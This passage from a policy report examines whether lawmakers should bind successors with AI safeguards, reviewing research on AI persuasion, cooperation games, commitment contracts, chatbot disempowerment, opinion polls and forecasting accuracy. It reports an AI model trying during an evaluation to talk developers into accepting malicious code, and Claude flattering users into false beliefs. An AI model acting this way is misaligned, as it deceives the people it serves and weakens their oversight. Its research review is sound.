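The size of a change in opinion doesn't show whether the change was for the better. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore compares AI's influence on opinion with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then state their views again. If people who talk to AI change their minds in the same direction as people who deliberate, that is some reason to think the AI's influence is benign. People who disagree about which policies are right can still accept this standard, because it concerns the process. Both sides of a debate over repealing a safeguard could agree beforehand on a similar test for whether successors have been corrupted.

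The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI systems, either about a set of these proposals or, in the control group, about travel. Nobody instructed the systems to persuade. About 44 per cent of the participants who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Average shifts on the proposals tended to match those in the deliberative polls, but the control group showed no such match.

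Of the 65 proposals, 34 concerned chatbots themselves, including whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to improve its service without telling them, and whether chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default. These questions affect the companies' products, and here too the AI systems moved people in broadly the same direction as deliberation had. This counts against the simplest version of the fear, that chatbots steer users toward whatever suits their makers.

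But it is weak evidence about any particular safeguard. A match across dozens of proposals could hide a bias on one, and a company would only need a bias on the proposal that threatened its business. Hewitt and colleagues suggest looking closely at any difference from the polls that would benefit a system's maker. The systems were also used as released, and a company that wanted to win a repeal vote could give its system other instructions, as the persuasion experiments did.

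The AI conversations left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans practically unchanged, whereas deliberation in the original polls had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly after the AI conversations, although the difference from the control group was not statistically clear. The researchers suspect that AI systems tell users what they want to hear, but did not test this. If successors consult chatbots separately instead of meeting their opponents, they may find it harder to assemble the two-thirds majority needed to repair an obsolete rule.

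The benchmark can become obsolete. The researchers left out topics such as immigration because the facts had changed since the polls were taken. They expect some of the polls they did use to need replacing soon, especially on AI, where the chatbot poll dates from 2023.

### Warnings and distrust

If people can learn to resist AI persuasion, founders have less reason to take decisions away from them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that AI systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in political opinions by about 48 per cent. When the researchers pooled raw changes instead of percentages, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling participants which side the AI would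 argue for made no clear additional difference, and their general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a more active exercise, in which participants played the part of an AI system in training. Their odds of giving in to a persuasive AI agent afterwards were 42 per cent lower than those of a control group.

These results weaken the premise that successors will not notice manipulation. A founder who fears it could require a warning whenever an AI system gives legislators or voters political information, and still leave the decision to the successors. But with a warning, about half of the effect remained, and neither result shows whether a warning still works after people have seen it many times.

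A warning can also make good advice less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also included a photograph of the head of OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, with a politician from that party.

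That version of the message reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. Among participants who saw no message, 34 per cent completely reversed their view, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw this one. Those who saw it also wrote and argued more, so they were working to resist the AI rather than ignoring it. They also became less willing to let politicians use AI to gather information about policy.

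An accusation of partisanship could therefore lead legislators to dismiss sound evidence against an obsolete limit. A company could make the same accusation against an AI adviser that reported a failed safety test. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning also weakens honest persuasion, and they leave this question for later work. *Train Yourself as an LLM* offers a hint of an answer, since trained participants who agreed to an ethical request for donations gave more than untrained ones. But those who agreed after training may have been unusually generous to begin with.

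### Decisions about AI policy

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI can persuade people to repeal an AI safeguard. Levy, Yang and Pelrine write in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) that researchers have acknowledged the threat but "not yet systematically studied" it. Levy and colleagues no longer consider it theoretical, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried during an evaluation to convince members of a software project to accept malicious code. Their paper describes five scenarios, including persuasion of researchers inside AI companies, and proposes ways to test them.

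*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) is closer to this report's subject. In it, 746 people helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. On privacy, for instance, the choices included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three procedures: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an AI agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Their policy views changed significantly under each procedure, and more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent represented them.

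Most participants preferred to speak for themselves but rated the discussion among agents as fair. Those ratings are weak evidence of who influenced the result. In 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent pulled the final budget closer to its principal's wishes when it was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four other models. An organisation that knew how to instruct its agents, or could afford a better model, would have an advantage that other participants might not see.

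Unlike successors deciding on a safeguard, these people had no existing rule to keep or repeal, and no record of how it had worked. The researchers also told the agents in the human study to be honest, whereas the fear about successors mostly concerns dishonest advisers.

A direct test would have to vary the safeguard's record as well as the adviser. Suppose that half the participants see evidence that a computation limit works, and half see evidence that it has become obsolete. Within each half, some get a neutral AI adviser and others get one that works for a company seeking repeal. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

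| Adviser | Vote to repeal a working limit | Vote to repeal an obsolete limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 80% |
| Company's | 60% | 85% |

With the company's adviser, participants would wrongly repeal a working limit three times as often, but they would still repeal an obsolete one more often than not. If limits became obsolete half the time, participants would decide wrongly in 37.5 per cent of cases, while an unchangeable limit would be wrong in 50 per cent. If only a quarter became obsolete, participants would be wrong in about 49 per cent of cases and the unchangeable limit in 25 per cent. The existing experiments estimate how far an adviser can move people (the comparison down a column), but not how well people under such influence still respond to evidence (the comparison across a row).

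### Votes that restrain a minority

People may also sacrifice the future without anyone persuading them to. Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), using a game in which each generation of five people shares a pool of 100 units. Each person may take up to 20 units and exchange them for money. The pool refills for the next generation if the group takes no more than 50 units in total; otherwise it is gone for good. After each generation, there is an 80 per cent chance that another follows. Players gain nothing themselves by leaving units in the pool.

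When people decided individually, 68 per cent took a fair share of ten units or fewer. Yet only 4 of the 18 pools due to pass to a second generation survived the first, and none was left by the fourth. A minority who took far too much usually destroyed the pool.

In another version, each person proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal, the third highest of the five. All 20 pools survived through every generation. Voting also worked fairly well when the researchers lowered the safe total so that people had to give up more, although each ten-unit cut reduced a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points.

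The vote had to bind everyone in the generation. When it bound only three of the five people and the other two could take what they liked, most pools failed. In simulations based on participants' choices, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under full voting and 1.5 per cent under partial voting. An AI safeguard that covers all but two companies might fail for the same reason.

However, no generation in the game could bind the next, and each voted not to empty the pool although it was free to. The experiment therefore supports binding rules within a generation, but it doesn't support letting founders take the vote away from their successors. Where most people are willing to restrain themselves, repeated majority votes can preserve a resource without a two-thirds requirement.

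If each of five players independently has a 68 per cent chance of taking a fair share, all five will do so only about 15 per cent of the time, but at least three will do so about 81 per cent of the time. Under voting, the share of restrained players rose to 88 per cent, probably because people no longer feared that others would exploit them, and at that rate a restrained majority is almost certain. If something lowered the share to 40 per cent, a restrained majority would form only about 32 per cent of the time. Majority voting therefore protects a safeguard when a few legislators are captured, but not when manipulation or impatience affects most of them.

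Later experiments support the main result. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the game with 415 people, some of whom were told only that the safe total lay between 30 and 50 units. Voting still sustained the pool much better than individual choice. These participants were closer to the position of people who regulate AI without knowing exactly where the danger starts, although the range they were given was accurate and nobody was paying to mislead them about it.

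Balmford and colleagues also cite an experiment by Milinski and others as evidence that cooperation can fall when elected representatives decide for their voters. This seriously limits how well the findings apply to legislatures, since the players in the successful versions voted for themselves.

Researchers have tried other remedies in similar games. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) found that letting members of a generation punish one another helped only partly. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* found that groups of three made more sustainable choices when one member was assigned to speak for future people. A founder could apply this by giving a representative of future people a seat on the committee that hears repeal bills, instead of making repeal harder.

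Successors who will live with the consequences may also behave better than strangers would. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50 per cent chance of passing the resource on to themselves. This increased cooperation, except when the players also heard recordings of people chatting. The researchers think the recordings made the group seem larger and each player's own stake seem smaller. If AI successors are only five years apart, most will have such a stake.

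None of these games measures impatience exactly, because someone who empties the pool for a bonus of a dollar or so is taking from strangers and may endorse the choice on reflection. The players also agree on what preserves the resource and learn nothing new about it from one generation to the next, so the rule can never become obsolete.

### Commitments that were too weak

Savings contracts are a closer test of impatience, because the person who gives in to temptation also bears the loss. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, ran a field experiment with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. Everyone made a savings plan for a coming expense, such as school fees, and received an ordinary savings account. A randomly chosen half could also open an account that required fixed deposits every week or two. Savers who missed their deposits had to pay a penalty they had chosen when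 they signed the contract.

Of those offered the account, 27 per cent took it. By the date they had chosen for their goals, people offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos (about $10) more than the control group, whose members had saved an average of 27 pesos. Self-binding worked well by that average, but 55 per cent of the people who opened the account defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after opening, so few of those savers benefited much before paying the penalty.

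Most savers either quit at once or finished the whole plan. Random shocks to income would have stopped them at various points, so bad luck does not explain this pattern well. John argues that many people knew they lacked self-control but underestimated how badly, and so chose penalties too small to change their behaviour. People who understood their weakness better were less likely to open the account. When they did open it, they set higher penalties and defaulted less.

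Other commitment schemes have had similar results. In a Philippine programme that John cites, smokers deposited money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. The offer increased the number who quit, but 66 percent of those who signed up failed the test and lost their deposits.

The fixed-deposit account raised savings about three times as much as an account that only restricted withdrawals. John notes that this fits Amador and colleagues' result about minimum savings. In their model, however, the later self cannot break the minimum, but John's savers could break it by paying, and most did.

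The equivalent mistake in an AI safeguard would be to set a fine for exceeding the computation limit that is small compared with the profit from a larger system. Companies would exceed the limit and pay the fine, and the founders might believe they had solved the problem when they had not prevented the harm. Founders who correctly foresee that their successors will be impatient can still misjudge how strong the restraint must be.

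The comparison with individual savers has limits. Unlike founders, savers restrained only themselves and knew their own past lapses. They also could not cancel the penalty after missing a deposit, whereas a legislature can repeal a fine in the same vote that waives the safeguard. And when legislators give in to temptation, most of the harm may fall on others, so a penalty that would deter a saver might not deter them.

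Stronger binding would have prevented some defaults, but John's withdrawal-restriction account shows that it can also make people lose their savings. Of those who opened an account, 79 per cent never made another deposit, and 45 per cent had chosen to lock their money until they reached a target amount. Those who had done both could not withdraw their money, which would stay in the bank until inactivity fees consumed it.

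## Evidence from AI use, lobbying and public opinion

Researchers choose the AI system and the subject of conversation in an experiment, whereas ordinary users choose both themselves. Officials and companies also have far more at stake than the small bonus a participant might earn. Observers of everyday use and lobbying have no control group, so they can seldom tell what caused a change, but they can see whether manipulation, impatience and capture are already common.

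### Distorted beliefs and surrendered judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and another, Raymond Douglas, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

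Their example resembles a debate over a safeguard. A woman must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland, or press her to put economic needs first when she otherwise would not. She might also see the facts clearly and value the forest, but submit an AI-drafted public comment that misstates her position.

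The researchers could rarely see what users valued or what they did afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One version of Claude discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. It also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user's regret at sending a message Claude had written.

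| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

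Sharma and colleagues consider the figures for actual harm a minimum, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. They also point out that although conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

The figures are less exact than they look. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that if Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases of belief distortion.

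The rate per conversation does not show how many people are affected, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over time. If severe cases of belief distortion were spread at random, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a one in three chance of at least one in a year. These cases are probably concentrated among fewer people, since users in distress had higher rates.

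The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential varied widely by subject. It was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent for society and culture, and less than 1 per cent for software. Anthropic's summary of the study gives a figure of about 3 per cent for legal and government matters. Signs of actual harm were most common in conversations on society and culture, at about 0.65 per cent.

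Flattery usually caused the distorted beliefs. Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, or that they were prophets, but it rarely invented facts. Most of these users sought agreement and built on it. Anthropic concludes that they are giving up their judgment voluntarily and "are not being passively manipulated".

Flattery can still be manipulation if it changes a belief without giving good reasons, but unlike a company's campaign for repeal, it pushes users further in the direction they already chose. A legislator who wanted to repeal a computation limit and one who wanted to keep it would both become more confident. This would not necessarily change the result of the vote, but it would make both of them slower to learn from new test results.

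### Users' ratings and the trend over a year

To look further back, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in subjects cannot fully explain the increase.

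The cause of the sharp increase is unclear. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic writes that flattery has declined from one generation of models to the next, which suggests that better-behaved models may not be enough to stop the trend.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and sometimes acted on them, rated their conversations above average.

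This supports the premise that successors may not notice when an AI system misleads them. If a message that Claude drafted starts a quarrel, the sender finds out within hours, but a false belief may never be exposed so clearly. Legislators who repealed a safeguard because of a falsified safety record might not see an accident for years.

AI companies use models of people's preferences to train their systems, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would encourage disempowering answers. They had one version of Claude draft 3,600 conversations that might invite such answers, kept the 360 most likely to draw them, and had another version generate 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest had little effect on the share of disempowering ones. This suggests that training with preference models does little to worsen or correct the problem.

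The study does not compare Claude's users with people who took their problems to a friend or a newspaper columnist, so it cannot show that AI has made anyone's judgment worse overall. It also does not look at legislators separately, although Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches.

Voters' direct reliance on AI was still limited before the American elections of November 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 21 per cent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for. That is already enough people to decide a close election if most of them received advice slanted the same way.

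### A public that wants AI to slow down

The same survey suggests that the public is not impatient for AI's benefits. In late September 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said it was developing too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation.

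Other pollsters found much the same. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63 per cent chose "too quickly" and 2 per cent "too slowly" in February 2026. YouGov (2026) found 71 and 2 per cent in early May. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly and 6 per cent too slowly.

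The wording of a question can change survey results, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, though many chose a neutral answer when one was offered. In the Pew survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the neutral answer.

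Some people want slower AI because of problems they expect soon, which is not quite the same as patience. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. A company could answer those objections by paying for the power and building elsewhere, without changing the danger of a catastrophe in ten years.

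Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that AI use was increasing while opinions of AI were growing more negative. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who used AI daily for personal activities rose from 14 to 21 per cent between April and November 2025, and the share who never used it for these activities fell from 51 to 38 per cent.

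People can use chatbots and still sincerely want AI development to slow, much as a driver can support a speed limit. One person who gives up chatbots does nothing to slow the industry. In the resource game that Hauser and colleagues ran, people took less once a vote bound everyone in their generation. But respondents give up nothing when they answer a general question about pace. A harder test would be to ask whether they would wait another eighteen months for a medical system that might treat a disease in their own family. Legislators who support safety reviews in principle but waive them for this winter's system could easily tell pollsters that they favor a slower pace.

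A person who thinks AI is moving too fast does not necessarily support a particular safeguard. In the Fox News poll, 63 per cent doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle it well. Some of these people might welcome a rule that later politicians could not easily change, but today's politicians would have to write it.

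### Why officials and companies may differ from the public

Voters do not directly decide how fast AI develops. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. They also report that some leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. In the same poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and slightly under half rated competition with China as highly important.

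His position is not necessarily impatient, since falling behind a military rival could do lasting harm. But it shows that policy may not be patient even when the public is. In the polls, the public looks a little like the restrained majority in the resource game, but no binding vote sets the pace of AI.

Competition may also push companies faster than the people in them would like. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human abilities, to end up ruling humanity. He did not prefer this outcome but thought nobody could now prevent it. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Teslo's further remark that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

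That is a request for something like a Ulysses contract, although it comes from a writer's conversations rather than a survey. It also points to a problem other than impatience, since a company can weigh the future correctly and still race because it expects its rivals to. Such a company might oppose a limit on itself alone but welcome one that also bound its rivals.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

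In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Successors who did this would give up some of their own power to keep or change a safeguard. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had helped start the argument with an October lecture at Harvard, where he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would replace people as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people accepted this because it seemed inevitable, not because they thought it good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus, and on 18 November he published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own.

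A week later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI would.

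His rivals took the other side without naming him. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. As Castro reports, he wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimate government or people's power to decide for themselves. He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

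In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei also accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Anthropic had gone public the week before and competes with their companies for customers, so each executive had a commercial reason to sound like the defender of human control. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements and called Mills's framing uncharitable. But Mowshowitz also argued that none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI.

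The leaders agree in public that AI should not govern. Their statements are evidence of what they think the public wants to hear, and perhaps of what they believe, but the statements do not commit their companies to anything. According to Mills, some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions to AI because they feared it would feed a public backlash. Public opinion therefore restrains what they say, and possibly what they do.

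Amodei's distinction is harder to apply to safeguards than to cars. Suppose a law lifts the computation limit for any system that passes a safety test, and an AI system runs the test because no human expert can follow it. Testing is a task, but the AI's result would settle a question the law was meant to leave to people. If inspectors could neither repeat the test nor reject its result, a legislature could hand the decision to the AI without voting to do so.

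Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the companies' attempt to build AI that could replace people, and that nobody would if asked. The polls on pace lend this some support, but none included that question. When a decision is left open to successors, they do not all get an equal say in it. If the law is silent, companies choose first, and later legislatures decide only how to respond.

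### Signs of capture

The gap between what the public wants and what the government does is consistent with capture but is weak evidence of it. If AI companies controlled federal policy and their leaders sincerely wanted a slowdown, the president would not be resisting one. The leaders' calls for a slowdown may be insincere, the companies may disagree with one another, or the government may have its own reasons. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing what the companies asked for in private with what they got.

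People also move between government and industry. Ball was a senior adviser on AI policy in the White House before he joined OpenAI. Such moves give companies staff who know how officials make decisions, and an official who hopes for a job in the industry may be reluctant to offend it. Movement between the two also helps governments hire people who understand the technology. One person's career is not evidence that anyone's decisions were biased.

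Campaign spending is easier to count, but neither the amount spent nor the number of races won measures influence. Suppose a group funded by AI companies spends $5 million on each of 20 races and loses 12. The money may still have had an effect, because its candidates might have lost 16 races without the help, and legislators elsewhere may quietly drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target. A group that won 18 races might have achieved nothing if it backed only candidates who were already far ahead. It would be more informative to compare the votes of similar legislators on a clause that benefits only the group's donors, between districts where the group spent money and districts where it did not.

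The companies also hold most of the evidence about how people use AI. Anthropic says that the analyses AI companies publish often address the companies' questions rather than outside researchers', and that public datasets lean toward more casual use. It has run a trial in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's users. *Who's in Charge?* shows that a company will sometimes publish unwelcome findings about its product, but outsiders cannot know what else it has found. Successors who want to know whether AI is distorting people's judgment may therefore have to ask the companies with the most to lose from the answer. Giving independent researchers a legal right to study such data would make that dependence less dangerous without restricting what successors could decide.

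### Today's public and later successors

Surveys of what people think about AI now, and records of how some of them use it, are more useful for predicting a repeal vote in two years than one in thirty. Most of today's voters formed their political views before they had used a chatbot, and many could still stop using one without much trouble. Voters in thirty years may have grown up with AI teachers and advisers and depend on AI for income or medical care.

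Differences between age groups give only a rough idea of what such people will think. In a YouGov survey from the end of May 2026, 28 per cent of adults under 45 said AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18 per cent of older adults, but majorities of every age group said it was advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac found the youngest adults the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes younger adults as deeply sceptical. Young people's views may also change as they grow older, whatever happens to the technology.

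Differences between countries are larger. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. American polls are therefore a poor guide to the views of the successors who would have to keep an international agreement. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful of the future. That is some evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people complacent, but wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways.

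Today's polls are evidence about founders at least as much as about successors, because a safeguard adopted now would reflect current opinion. If most people want slower AI, founders have a rare chance to legislate. They also have an incentive to make the rule hard to change before public opinion shifts, even though the public could be wrong.

Researchers could learn more about successors by asking the same people every year about specific safeguards and recording how much they use AI and for what. For example, support for the computation limit might fall by 30 points over five years among people who rely on AI for news and by 5 points among similar people who do not. If safety tests had found nothing new in that time, researchers would have reason to suspect that AI had changed the first group's minds by something other than evidence. If support fell equally in both groups after several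 reassuring tests, that would look more like learning. The comparison would become harder each year, as fewer people remained who did not use AI.

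## How well forecasts of AI have held up

Anyone who writes a lasting rule is making a forecast, even without stating a date or probability. Founders who set a computation limit, for example, assume that systems above it will stay more dangerous than systems below it. Nobody scores them on such assumptions, but since 2021 researchers have asked experts and skilled amateurs for probabilities on precise questions about AI, and many of those questions now have answers.

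### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores predictions that 169 people made in 2022 about threats to humanity. Some forecasters were specialists in fields such as AI or climate, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records of predicting political events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four about how well AI systems would do on tests.

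| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Their score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

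Whatever made AI systems better at one test probably helped with the others, so the four results are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The participants also made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Founders therefore cannot correct their forecasts just by assuming that every technology will arrive sooner than they expect.

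Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show an advantage over the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. Safeguards matter most when something unlikely does happen, so these results may give founders only limited reason to write a trend into a rule, such as a threshold that moves every year.

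People who forecast the short-run questions well were about as worried about long-term catastrophe as people who forecast them badly. A legislature that took advice only from the most accurate forecasters would probably still hear the full range of opinion on how dangerous AI is.

### Looking one year ahead

Shorter-range forecasts have done better, at least for AI benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI researchers and superforecasters both badly underestimated scores on the MATH benchmark. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

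Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how that year would end. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results, some of which appear here:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
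| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the test scores well but did much worse on revenue and public opinion. They were an unusual group, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet even they predicted only about half of the actual revenue. Safeguards are meant to limit AI's effects on the world, so accurate forecasts of test scores are only modestly reassuring for founders.

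Successors also have to forecast, and starting later does not always make their forecasts accurate. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI time horizons. A system's time horizon here is the length of software task, measured in hours of expert work, that it completes 80 per cent of the time. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That rise was more than four-fifths of the increase experts had expected over eight months.

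In August and September 2025, the same panel had made forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) puts the experts' median probability that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, at 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. One specialist wrote that current AI did not seem able to do such creative work "at all". A year later OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics, and independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs.

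The panel's question is still formally open, because a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute has recognised it, at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave 2027 only 2 per cent because of this condition. The low probabilities therefore reflect expectations about both AI and how long the institute will take to recognise a solution. Founders could unintentionally build a similar delay into a safeguard, because a rule that takes effect only when an official body recognises a new ability could start years after AI systems have acquired it.

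Other forecasts have been too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own group's detailed scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The leaders' six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. Founders who want the best estimate of speed may therefore have to ask these leaders, whom their safeguard would restrain and who gain when investors expect fast progress.

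### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI have no score yet, but researchers can compare successive surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do the same for every occupation. These are the years by which respondents, taken together, gave an even chance:

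| Survey of AI researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
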